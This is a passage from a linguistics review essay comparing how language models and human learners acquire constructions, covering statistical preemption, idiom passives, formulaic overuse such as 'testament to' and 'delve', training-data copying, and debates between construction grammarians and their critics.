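In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report that models do show preemption. They measured how much less probability 14 base models assigned to unconventional wordings, such as *donated the library the books*, than to conventional ones. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, the difference in log probability averaged 2.41 bits per word for dative verbs that strongly favour one construction and 0.33 for verbs that occur freely in both. Across 80 verbs, this difference correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences.

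The researchers also compared 20 verbs that have one dominant competing wording with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. The difference was 2.36 bits for the first group and 0.91 for the second, which entrenchment alone would not predict. All of these verbs are familiar, so the results don't conflict with those for *asneld*. But the measure of preemption was essentially the share of a verb's uses that have the conventional wording, so a model that had only learned how often *donate* occurs in each construction could produce much the same pattern.

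Guo and colleagues tested for a causal effect by training GPT-2 further on text in which ten verbs appeared three times as often in their conventional construction. The difference in surprisal between the unconventional and conventional wordings grew by 0.73 bits. Wang and colleagues object that this difference can grow just because the conventional wording has become more probable, without the unconventional one becoming less so. In their own models, *go*, *laugh* and *sneeze* appeared to show preemption by this measure, but exposure to sentences like *She made me laugh* had made *Tommy laughed me* more probable.

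Children seem to learn the opposite from such sentences. Boyd and Goldberg describe a 1999 experiment in which Patricia Brooks and Michael Tomasello taught invented verbs to six- and seven-year-olds. Some heard only *The cow is chamming*, and others also heard *Ernie's making the cow cham*. Those who heard both were less than half as likely as the others to say *Ernie chammed the cow*.

Wang and colleagues did find weak preemption at a more general level. They removed all 7,452 sentences of the *made me laugh* type from the training text, whatever the verb. The resulting models gave somewhat higher probabilities to sentences like *Tommy laughed me* than did models trained without the same number of other sentences. The construction as a whole apparently lowers the probability of its rival, although its use with one particular verb does not. The training text had only 99 examples with *laugh*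 and 15 with *smile*, so an effect for single verbs might emerge with more data.

The closest parallel to the students who heard *ablim* comes from models exposed to a new verb in one dative construction. In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, Misra and Kim (2024) found that such models sometimes extended the verb to the other construction. How readily they did so depended on features of the exposure sentences, such as whether the recipient was a pronoun. Models may therefore be sensitive to some of the circumstances that make a sentence preemptive. Misra and Kim present this as a hypothesis for experiments with people.

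### The passive of *kick the bucket*

Nobody seems to have tested how models learn that *kick the bucket* loses its figurative meaning in the passive. The closest evidence is about ordinary verbs. People reject *One hour was lasted by the meeting*, but the rarity of *last* in the passive can't be the whole reason, because they accept *The editor was defenestrated by the writer*, though few have heard *defenestrate* in the passive.

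In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) trained models on 100 million words of web text. For 28 verbs, the models' preference for the active over the passive correlated with people's at about 0.9. They then made the passives of some ordinary verbs as rare in the training data as those of verbs that resist the passive. For *drop*, they kept 18 of 1,146 passives and nearly all of the 3,279 actives, to match the ratio for *last*.

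The passive of *drop* was less acceptable to models trained on the altered text. The same happened in all 12 combinations of verbs, but in only one combination the altered verb became as resistant to the passive as the verb it imitated. Meaning had a separate effect, since verbs are easier to use in the passive when the event affects the object, as dropping a cup does.

*Kick the bucket* should resist the passive both because it almost always occurs in the active and because *the bucket* doesn't refer to anything affected by the event. A model could therefore give the figurative passive a low probability without preemption. People may not need preemption here either. Preemption requires situations in which a hearer would expect the passive but hears the active, and speakers have little reason to make *the bucket* the subject when it refers to nothing.

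To measure the role of frequency, researchers could retrain models on text in which the passive of *spill the beans* is as rare as the passive of *kick the bucket*. If frequency alone explains the difference between the two idioms, the retrained models should rate both passives equally unacceptable. If the meaning of *the beans* also matters, they should still rate *The beans were spilled* as more acceptable than *The bucket was kicked*.

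A new idiom would be a harder test, because the model would have no history of use to hold it back. Researchers could define two invented idioms in a prompt, one with a noun that stands for something, like *the beans*, and one with a noun that stands for nothing, like *the bucket*. Both would appear only in the active. People should accept the passive more readily when the noun stands for something. A model that accepted both passives equally would be extending the pattern without the restraint that people show. To test for preemption, the researchers could then add conversations in which the speaker uses the first idiom in the active even though the passive would have suited the context. A learner capable of preemption should begin to avoid that passive, unless something else in the sentence explains the speaker's choice.

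## The formulaic expressions that models produce themselves

Most experiments on idioms give a model a phrase to interpret or judge, but models also write text themselves. A usage-based account predicts that learners will reproduce a formula about as often as they have encountered it. Pretraining should have the same effect, because a model's average surprisal is lowest when its probabilities match the proportions in its training text. If *a guess* follows *hazard* 49% of the time, a well-trained model should write *a guess* after *hazard* 49% of the time.

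This works only if the program that runs the model picks each continuation in proportion to its probability. Many programs adjust the probabilities first, using a setting called temperature:

share of continuation w = P(w)^(1/T) ÷ Σ P(v)^(1/T), summed over all continuations v

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and as it approaches 0, the program's chance of picking the most probable continuation approaches 100%. Suppose *a guess* has a probability of 49% and 51 alternatives have 1% each. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of *a guess* to 98%. A model can therefore overuse a formula even if it learned the formula's frequency correctly.

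### *Testament to* in model and human English

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, built collections of model-written English and Czech to match existing human-written ones. For English, they gave models the first 500 words of each of 500 British texts and had them continue. The rest of each text, about 1,500 words, served as the human comparison. The 13 models came from five companies and ranged from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-4.5.

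*Testament to* occurs 222 times per million words in the model text and 7 times per million in the human corpus. *A testament to the* occurs 163 times per million in the model text and never in the human corpus. That corpus has only about a million words, so the true human rate could be as high as 3 per million. Even at that rate, the models would use the phrase over 50 times as often.

The excess of *testament to* comes mainly from instruction-tuned models. The phrase is rare or absent in text from the two base models, davinci-002 and the 405-billion-weight base version of Llama 3.1. Each base model wrote only about half a million words, in which a person would use the phrase three or four times. Their output is therefore consistent with the human rate, but the sample is too small to measure the base models' rate precisely.

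The tuned models were also told to write at least five thousand words in the same style, while the base models just continued the text. The tuned models wrote some texts at a temperature of 0, and the base models wrote all of theirs at 1. Some of the excess could come from these differences, though they don't explain why so many models produce this particular phrase. Milička and colleagues suggest that developers tune models on text written by other models, which would spread a formula from one company's models to another's.

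In the Czech results, the most frequent four-word sequence in the model text occurs 346 times per million words, against 15 for the most frequent one in the human text. Much of that figure comes from one Gemini model that tended to get stuck in loops, so averages across models can mislead. GPT-4.5 used few formulas, so tuning doesn't always produce a large excess of them.

### Why models write *delve*

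*Delves* occurred 0.21 times per million words in medical abstracts from 2020 and 14.38 times in those from early 2024. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 word forms that had become much more common for no obvious reason and that GPT-3.5 used more than people did when writing abstracts. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news and older scientific abstracts, so pretraining text is an unlikely explanation. They also found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially frequent, although some commentators had suggested that the people who rate models' answers speak varieties in which *delve* is common.

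A second study by Juzek and Ward, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. Each version continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, producing over two million words. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| *nuanced* | 0.6 | 51.4 |
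| *firstly* | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| *reliance* | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| *underscore* (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| *radar* | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 corresponds to only about one use, so the exact ratios are unreliable. *Radar* is probably on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar. The overall pattern is much more reliable, because the tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

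Juzek and Ward attribute the difference to training on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. To test this, they made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, with many of the favoured words in one abstract of each pair and few in the other. They recruited 400 people, mostly from Africa because companies often hire raters from the Global South. After excluding nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

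They report this preference as highly significant (p < 0.01), but that test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their regression allows for differences between people and items, but it tests whether the preference differs from 0%, not from 50%. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment with 201 people in India found no overall preference for such words, and participants disliked abstracts with *delve* in the first sentence.

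Even a slight preference could matter, because training can amplify it. In the standard mathematical treatment, ideal preference training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

(p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, a preference of 52.4% multiplies the odds by 2.6. That is a large effect for such a slight preference, but far smaller than the increase for *nuanced*. Juzek and Ward have good evidence that something after pretraining causes the overuse, but much weaker evidence that it is the raters' taste in words.

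### A reward for goblins

A company can examine its own training more directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT came to mention goblins in its metaphors. Its use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. It mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

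Developers had encouraged the Nerdy personality with a reward signal, an automatic score that the model is trained to increase. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, answers with *goblin* or *gremlin* tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem. As training made the words more common with the Nerdy prompt, they became more common without it by nearly the same proportion. Later training examples also included model-written answers containing the words. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

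This is better causal evidence than the rating experiment, although it concerns a few words at one company, and OpenAI doesn't report that human raters liked the mentions of goblins. It also separates the effects of reward and exposure, which look alike in the finished text. A reward can make a word more common even if it was rare in the model's training data, which a theory based on frequency of exposure doesn't predict. Training on answers that often mention goblins adds exposure, and the theory does predict that this will make the model mention them more.

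Exposure to these expressions may also be changing how people speak. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), words such as *delve* and *meticulous* abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release, based on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Some speakers may have read from scripts that a model helped to write, but a separate analysis of 22 million words of unscripted podcast speech found the same trend. Nearly all of Juzek and Ward's 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models probably sped up an existing change.

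### Overused patterns with open slots

Counting single words won't reveal that a model overuses a pattern whose words vary. *Antislop* (2025) therefore counted sentences of the form *It's not X, it's Y*, which were up to 6.3 times as common in some models' writing as in human writing. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that preference training probably makes this construction more common, as it does single words. But the paper compares people only with tuned models, and acknowledges that this comparison cannot establish the cause.

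Pretraining may contribute more to models' repeated grammatical patterns than to their use of words like *delve*. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for repeated sequences, which they call templates. For example, *creates a unique and intense viewing* follows the template verb, article, adjective, conjunction, adjective, noun. When models summarised film reviews, an average of 95% of their summaries contained at least one common six-word template, compared with 46% of human summaries. The gap nearly disappeared for medical reviews, where people also write formulaically.

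For one tuned model, OLMo-7B, the researchers could search the pretraining data. About 75% of its templates were among the most common sequences there, compared with about a third of randomly chosen sequences. The model had learned to expect these templates by the first saved copy, after 4 billion tokens. It therefore learned most of these patterns before tuning. Tuning may still have affected how often the model uses them, because a pattern can be common in the training text and still be overused.

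### How much text models copy

Researchers usually measure copying by counting how many of a text's word sequences are new:

novelty(n) = sequences of n words that never occur in the training text ÷ all sequences of n words in the generated text

The sentence *She hazarded a wild guess* has three sequences of three words. If only *hazarded a wild* is missing from the training text, the sentence's novelty at that length is one third. Longer sequences are more likely to be new, so a novelty figure means little without a human text for comparison.

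In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) compared human text with text generated by GPT-2 and by small models trained on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, meaning absent from the training data, compared with 6% in human text. Sequences longer than about six words were new more often in the models' text than in human text, although GPT-2 occasionally copied passages of over 1,000 words.

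The pattern reversed with a larger model. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched all 334 billion tokens of the Pile for sequences generated by Pythia-12b, a base model. The model's two-token sequences were new 8% of the time, compared with 5% in human text, while its ten-token sequences were new 93% of the time, compared with 98%. Scale may explain the reversal, since larger Pythia models copied more than smaller ones. The choice of human text may also matter. Merrill and colleagues used texts written after the Pile was complete, because a quarter of the documents held back from the Pile for testing shared a 50-token sequence with the training text. Similar duplicates could have made McCoy and colleagues' human text look less original.

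Temperature had a larger effect than any of these differences. At 0.5, the novelty of Pythia's ten-token sequences fell from 93% to 71%.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports the newest measurements, which cover three base models, including OLMo 3 with 32 billion weights. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, the longest sequence that an answer shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the average was 25 to 32. The ordinary prompts did not occur whole in the training data, but they shared sequences of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it by chance. They were much shorter than the answers, so they had fewer opportunities to match.

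Less than 1% of answers to everyday sentences included a copied sequence of at least 50 tokens. With no prompt, 41% of OLMo 3's outputs did, and the copied text was mostly coding exercises and program code. These are formulas in a sense, but few people would call them idioms. Barmina and colleagues warn against applying their figures to tuned models. For chat models, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that copying depended on the task. Half of the stories from one set of prompts shared no 50-character passage with the web, while in half of the invented travel blogs such passages made up over 5% of the text.

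### What counts of word sequences miss

*The sleepier the plumber got, the louder his parrot sang* probably contains few long word sequences that anyone has written before. A novelty count would therefore give it a high score for originality, but it would give the same words in random order about the same score. The count misses that the sentence follows the pattern *the X-er, the Y-er* because it can't represent a fixed part with open slots.

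Novelty counts also don't measure overuse. *A testament to the* counts as old whether a model writes it once or 163 times per million words, while the longer sequence *a testament to the plumber's patience* counts as new. A model could therefore score well for novelty on ten-word sequences while using the same formula on every page.

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) measures repetition within a text by counting how many of its word sequences are distinct. In samples of about eight million words, 69% of the four-word sequences were distinct in model text and 89% in human text. Shaib and colleagues matched parts of speech to find copies in which some details had changed. For instance, OLMo-7B reproduced a sentence about industrial rents almost word for word but changed the price. In a sample of frequently repeated passages, they counted 6.4% as memorised with this method, compared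 with 5.3% with exact matching.

None of these measures can detect whether an old phrase has a new meaning in its context. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in human and model-written fiction. In about 91% of their judgments on the most novel quarter of expressions, the writers did not rate the expression as creative. Yet one writer praised *That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers*, which is made of familiar sequences, for its emotional foreshadowing. Wordplay on an idiom often works the same way, since the speaker may leave every word unchanged.

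### Which stage of training a claim concerns

The frequency account fits base models better than tuned ones, but not perfectly. Even at a temperature of 1, Pythia-12b repeated more long sequences than people do. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared human replies in conversations with those of five base models and their tuned versions. All ten models reused more of the other speaker's vocabulary than people did. Tuning made the replies even closer in meaning to what the other speaker had said, but reduced the excess vocabulary overlap in three of the five pairs.

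Anyone who claims that language models reproduce formulas as usage-based learners do therefore has to specify the training stage and the temperature. Hofmann and colleagues' results with GPT-J are evidence about learning from exposure, because GPT-J is a base model. If GPT-4o favours a phrase, the cause could be its pretraining text, later training examples written by other models, or a reward unrelated to how often people use the phrase.

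## Where model learning and human learning differ

Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Goldberg doubted that a model trained only on text would ever use language like a person. Constructions exist so that people can communicate, and text leaves out much of the situation in which they communicate. ChatGPT changed her mind, and she now thinks language models have more in common with usage-based learners than with the rule systems of generative grammar. Some of her colleagues accept that the models use language well but deny that this reveals much about people.

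### The case for the comparison

Goldberg lists several parallels between people and models. Both compress their experience and so keep an imperfect record of it, both treat a new case like similar familiar ones, and both learn to follow the conventions of the language around them. Predicting the next word also gives a model a way to find open slots. After *drive me up the*, one continuation is very likely, but after *drive me* there are many. A rise in uncertainty marks the slot, and the likely continuations indicate what can fill it. Goldberg acknowledges that neural networks have compressed and predicted text for decades, so these parallels can't explain why recent models are so much better.

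Weissweiler and colleagues argue that some apparent failures of models also support comparing them to people. In a 2020 test called COGS, models had to translate sentences into logical formulas. Training on sentences like *Jane gave the cake to John* was supposed to prepare them for *Jane gave John the cake*, but they did poorly. People don't switch freely between these patterns either, since their choice depends on the verb, their dialect and what the conversation has already mentioned. That is a fair criticism of the test, but the models' failures are humanlike only if they occur with the same verbs that people resist switching.

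In *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, Ambridge and Blything (2024) asked text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, to rate sentences such as *Someone barked the dog* and *Someone made the dog bark* from 1 to 5. For each verb, the difference between the two ratings measures the preference for one pattern over the other. The model's differences correlated at 0.92 with those of adult speakers (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 0.95) and account for about 85% of the variation between verbs.

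Statistical preemption also predicts which verbs people will reject, but a researcher first has to decide what to count. It isn't obvious whether *She laughed him out of town* is evidence that *laugh* can take an object, or whether *She dropped him a hint* counts towards *drop*. The model produced its ratings without anyone making these decisions.

However, linguists have published sentences like *Someone laughed the man* for decades, marked as unacceptable with an asterisk, and the model may have learned from those examples. New verbs would avoid this problem. Ambridge and Blything informally tested three, defined as particular ways of laughing, falling and disappearing. They used a different model because OpenAI had withdrawn the first. On a scale from 0 to 100, its preference for the version with *made* was 75.5 or 75.6 for each verb, which they took as evidence that it used the verbs'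 meanings. But people would prefer *made* with all three verbs, so a model that scored sentences with *made* higher regardless of the verb would give the same result. A new verb for a way of rolling, which should work with or without *made*, would have distinguished between these explanations.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) make the broadest argument in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with replies from other researchers. They start with a vision network trained to label pictures. Its early layers came to detect edges, as the visual cortex does, and its later layers resembled later stages of processing in primates. Futrell and Mahowald explain this with the contravariance principle. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, has many solutions, but a problem with many competing demands has few,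 so different systems should arrive at similar solutions. They expect the same to hold for language.

The linguist Philip Resnik replied that language, unlike object recognition, breaks down into very distinct subproblems, so models and people needn't arrive at the same solutions. Sharks, for example, find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answered that dolphin researchers could still learn a lot from a shark. That is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't give us grounds to expect them to learn idioms as people do.

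### The amount of text

Children hear roughly 7 to 10 million words a year, according to an estimate that Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson (2026) cite in *Linguistics should not stop worrying about languages other than English*. The table converts the sizes of several text collections into years of childhood, at 10 million words a year.

| Text | Size | Years of a child's input |
|---|---|---|
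| BabyLM corpus | 100 million words | 10 |
| Icelandic Gigaword Corpus | 2.6 billion words | 260 |
| RoBERTa's training text | about 30 billion words | 3,000 |
| ChatGPT's training text, by Goldberg's figure | 300 billion words | 30,000 |
| Qwen 3's training text | about 36 trillion tokens | up to 3.6 million |

Qwen 3's figure is a maximum because a token is often shorter than a word.

The best reply is that a model may not need most of this text to learn a language. Ambridge and Blything mention that much of it may teach the model about the world, which a child learns about by living in it. Models trained on a human-scale amount of text support this reply for form, but they failed to learn what *let alone* means. People and models therefore learn from different amounts of language, and limiting a model to a child's share also affects what it ends up knowing.

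Language models sometimes fail to learn patterns that children learn, even when the models have more text to learn from. In Icelandic sentences like *The girl is a good teacher*, the adjective has to match the gender of *teacher*, not that of *girl*. Ármannsson and three other researchers tested leading models from 2024 on this pattern. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones, but the best model was right only 57% of the time and almost all the others scored below chance. Children seem to know the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words. The models were probably trained on far more Icelandic than that, and a search of the Gigaword corpus found no exceptions.

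Models are sometimes worse at rating sentences than their probabilities would suggest, so the test may understate what they had learned. Still, the result is hard to explain with a theory of learning from frequency, because the text contained plenty of consistent evidence. A usage-based linguist could attribute the result to interference from sentences like *The girl is good*, where the adjective does match *girl*, but would then have to explain why the same sentences don't mislead children.

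### Interaction and purpose

One of the most serious objections comes from researchers who favour a usage-based theory. Bunzeck, Zarrieß, Hartmann and Lieven (2026), in *No usage-based linguistics without language use*, agree that language models are further evidence that language relies heavily on recurrent, fixed patterns. But they think Futrell and Mahowald reduce the theory to its statistics. Usage-based linguists also hold that people learn language by interacting with each other, whereas models learn from written records of other people's interactions.

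According to Goldberg, children come to a conversation assuming that other people are trying to tell them something and that there is a right way to do things. Preschool children and chimpanzees can both learn a series of steps that leads to a reward. When an easier way becomes obvious, the chimpanzees take it, while the children keep following the steps they were shown. Chimpanzees also fail to understand when an experimenter points to hidden food, although they understand when the experimenter reaches for it as a competitor.

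This could matter for preemption, because a child learns from *explain it to me* to avoid *explain me it* only if she recognises what the speaker meant. A learner who is poor at inferring what speakers mean will miss some of this evidence, which is one possible reason the models in the experiment with *asneld* didn't show preemption.

Goldberg replies that developers now give models a purpose. Post-training rewards answers that people rank as helpful, honest and harmless, which she compares to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers cooperate by being relevant, truthful and brief. In a 2022 OpenAI study, a model with 1.3 billion weights did better after this training than one with 175 billion weights did without it. Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), similarly points out that base models encode an enormous amount of knowledge about language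 and the world but are poor at conversation.

The OpenAI comparison measured which answers people preferred, which is what the training had aimed to improve. Models and children also learn in a different order. A model learns most of its constructions in pretraining and only afterwards learns to be helpful, whereas a child tries to communicate from the beginning, and what she wants to say affects which phrases she hears and remembers.

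Futrell and Mahowald answer that the lack of interaction is a limit of present research, not of language models in principle. They may be right, but a future model that learned through conversation would support Bunzeck and his colleagues' version of the theory as much as Futrell and Mahowald's.

People and models clearly differ in the role interaction plays in their learning, but its effect on what they end up knowing is less certain, because text records a good deal about the purposes of constructions. Goldberg asked GPT-4 to interpret *I'm officially "slows down at all of the yellow traffic lights" years old*. In her research with a colleague, people found that treating a phrase as a single word like this sounded wittier and implied more shared experience. GPT-4 explained the sentence correctly and recognised its humour. This was a single prompt in March 2023, but it shows that a model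 can learn a construction's social effect without having taken part in ordinary social life.

### Sights, sounds and situations

Goldberg writes that nobody could learn a new language just by listening to the radio, even for a billion years. People learn what words mean partly by noticing what is going on when others say them, while a text model can learn only from the other words around them.

Ambridge and Blything reply that people learn many words in the same way. Few English speakers have seen a monarch abdicate, so most must have learned *abdicate* from the words used around it. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman showed in 1985 that blind children learn how to use *see*. Words such as *seem* and *any* don't correspond to anything visible.

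These examples show that a learner can acquire some meanings from language alone, but both learners already know many other meanings from experience. Somebody who works out *abdicate* from a history book already knows what it is to leave a job. A blind child can touch, hear and talk to the people who use the word *see*. A text-only model has to learn every word from language alone. The claim that this is possible is much stronger, and the success of such models is better evidence for it than either example is.

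Sensory experience affects how people learn and probably some of what they know, though the experiment with *dance with the deer* was poor evidence for this. The clearest gap is in sound. Weissweiler and colleagues include intonation among the features that can belong to a construction's form. In *Him be a doctor?*, the speaker's voice conveys disbelief, which writing shows only with a question mark. De Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema argue in *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models* that many interesting questions about language involve things writing doesn't capture, and they recommend studying models that learn from audio.

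Training human-scale models on speech, pictures or video would match childhood more closely than giving them more text. To test whether the extra information helps with constructions, researchers would have to keep the words the same. For example, they could train one model on recordings and another on transcripts of those recordings. If intonation matters, the model trained on recordings should be better at telling an incredulous *Him be a doctor?* from an ordinary question, but hardly better at constructions with the same intonation as the sentences around them.

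### Remembered episodes and adjusted weights

An exemplar model learns a phrase by adding an item to a list. In Nosofsky's formula, the new item contributes one more similarity to the sum and leaves the other items alone. A language model learns by gradient descent, which makes a small change to many weights at once:

new weights = old weights − η · ∇L

Here L is the surprisal of the text the model has just read, ∇L describes how changing each weight would affect L, and η is a small number that sets the step size. All expressions share these weights, so each step can slightly change how the model treats thousands of expressions.

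Because each training step changes a model's weights only slightly, a single sentence in pretraining usually has little lasting effect. A person may remember a striking phrase for years after hearing it once, along with who said it, and can use it in later conversations. A model can use a new phrase in its prompt immediately, but reading the prompt doesn't change its weights, so the model can no longer use the phrase once the text is removed.

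Goldberg's view of constructions as overlapping, imperfect memory traces reduces the difference, because such traces are more like a network's weights than like Nosofsky's list. Ambridge and Blything also compare models with exemplar theories, saying that a model is "storing" each utterance or in some other sense "representing" it. That wording could describe either a list of sentences or a set of weights that retains no individual sentence.

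Ambridge goes further in *Mutually assured disruption*, his 2026 reply to Futrell and Mahowald. He calls language models an existence proof that a learner can acquire grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories, or even building them, "except in the most distributed, emergent sense". The claim about starting without them is well supported. The exception weakens the claim about not building them, because researchers have found much abstract structure inside models, and structure spread across many weights can still function as a category.

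Ambridge also describes differences in the course of learning. Children hear the same forms in bursts. Their memory holds little at first and grows with age, whereas a transformer can consult thousands of earlier words from the start. Children are also so sensitive to frequent chunks that they make characteristic errors. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, add that children pass through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them don't. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argue that formal linguistic theory explains the path of acquisition better than language models do.

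These are differences in how people and models learn, and two learners can gain the same knowledge in different ways. But if the finding that models generalise over tokens and people over types holds up, people and models also differ in what they end up knowing.

Shared mistakes don't show that two learners have the same kind of memory. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son, and the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Goldberg gave GPT-4 a version which stated that the surgeon was the boy's adoptive father, and GPT-4 still answered that the surgeon was his "adopted mother". Two of her colleagues made the same mistake. The familiar riddle evidently misled both the people, who could remember hearing it, and the model, whose weights had been adjusted by training on many copies of it.

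### Does success by a powerful learner explain anything?

In 2023, Piantadosi argued that language models undermine almost every strong claim generative linguists have made about innate knowledge of language. Roni Katzir replied that the models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition, and Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz published a separate reply. Futrell and Mahowald credit Kodner and his colleagues with the comparison that an ornithologist has little to learn from a jet engine, even though birds and jet engines both make flight possible.

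Other critics compare neural networks to epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict how the planets moved around the Earth. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so we learn nothing from their success about why planets move as they do. If a network can learn any pattern, its success with English is equally uninformative.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that a model able to represent any pattern does not necessarily learn every pattern equally easily. Very large networks can memorise their data and still generalise well, apparently because they tend to find simple solutions. Statisticians used to think that a learner could generalise only if it was restricted to a small range of hypotheses. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained models on text in which every verb came right after its subject. The models then preferred *The key to the cabinets is on the table*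 to the version with *are*, although matching the verb to the nearest noun would have fitted the training text just as well.

Researchers have tested these preferences further with "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages are supposed to follow. In 2024, Julie Kallini and others, including Futrell and Mahowald, found that models learned English faster than any of the altered versions in the study. Bowers and Mitchell (2026), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that several versions were almost as easy to learn as English. The hardest version put words in random order, so there was no order to learn. Another used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so learning it amounts to learning many languages at once.

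Bowers and Mitchell also cite studies, one of them co-written by Katzir, in which models learned fully or partly reversed English about as well as normal English. This isn't surprising if models mainly favour languages in which words that predict each other are close together, one of the preferences Futrell and Mahowald identify. Reversing a sentence leaves the distances between its words unchanged.

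Researchers also dispute the evidence about people. Both sides cite a 2003 study in which Mariacristina Musso and others taught people real and impossible rules of Italian. Bolhuis and colleagues emphasise that a brain network including Broca's area responded differently to the impossible rules, while Futrell and Mahowald emphasise that people learned those rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. If people can learn impossible rules, then learning them doesn't disqualify a language model as an account of human learning, though the model may still learn them in a different way.

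Construction grammarians have less at stake here than generative linguists, because they don't claim that an innate grammar rules out such languages. Goldberg attributes the similarities between languages to what people use constructions for and to general limits on thought. On her view, a learner without human purposes or memory might well learn a language that no community would develop. But the more human language depends on purposes and memory limits, the less a model without them can help explain why languages are the way they are.

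### Could any result count against the theory?

Construction grammarians can find support in almost any result. They can say that usage was enough if a model learns a pattern from text, that language isn't made of rules if the model fails a test based on rules, and that the model lacks human experience if it extends *asneld* where people wouldn't. Weissweiler and colleagues also allow for constructions that behave just like rules, as a limiting case, so even perfectly regular behaviour wouldn't contradict them. Each explanation may be right, but none of these results tests the theory, because it can accommodate all of them.

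Ambridge and Blything argue that the model itself is the theory, and that it is easy to test because it makes an exact prediction for every sentence. Critics, including Kodner and his colleagues, object that nobody knows what such a model is doing. Ambridge and Blything reply that its code specifies every detail, and that a theory of something as complicated as language needn't be intuitive.

However, the code specifies how a model learns, not what it has learned about *laugh*. Two models with the same code but different training text could make different predictions, and it would be unclear which part of the theory was wrong. Researchers also can no longer test text-davinci-002 on new verbs because OpenAI withdrew it. Open models solve the problem of access, but it would still be unclear which part of the theory was wrong if their predictions differed.

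Futrell and Mahowald think the success of language models favours usage-based theories because the models come from that tradition. Unlike a generative linguist, a researcher who worked on neural networks in the 1980s could say that she had always expected this to work. But they agree with the linguist Tom McCoy that models might succeed because they have learned the formal structures that generative linguists describe. If that is true, Futrell and Mahowald would call it a striking victory for generative linguistics.

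Construction grammarians can make similarly risky predictions about how models will change when given something they lack. For example, anyone who attributes the lack of preemption to missing context should predict that models will use preempted forms less when they get that context. The explanation is wrong if models with that context keep using those forms as often as before.

### Grammars that researchers can read

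Other researchers build computer models from explicit constructions. *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (Van Eecke and Beuls, 2026) uses Fluid Construction Grammar, software that stores each construction in a form people can read. The paper's program learns from sentences in which people have marked who did what to whom, and a separate parser supplies the phrase structure.

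The program creates three constructions from the sentence *Old Li Jingtang still tells visitors old war stories*. The first matches the verb *tell*. The second pairs an arrangement of phrases with the roles of speaker, hearer and message, without mentioning *tell*. The third supplies the sense "pass along information". The program links the three and counts how often they occur together. It can then analyse *Moses told the people every command in the law*, and if it encounters *give you an introduction*, it can reuse the same arrangement of phrases with a new verb.

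After 154,391 sentences, the grammar had 40,688 constructions, almost half of which had occurred only once. The double object construction appeared 650 times with *give*, 128 times with *tell* in this sense and 62 times with *show*, but never with *explain*. Researchers can read these counts directly from the grammar, but they need an experiment to find out what a language model has learned about *explain*. In a test on 1,000 new sentences, a version of the grammar found about 76% of the marked material, and about 76% of what it found was correct.

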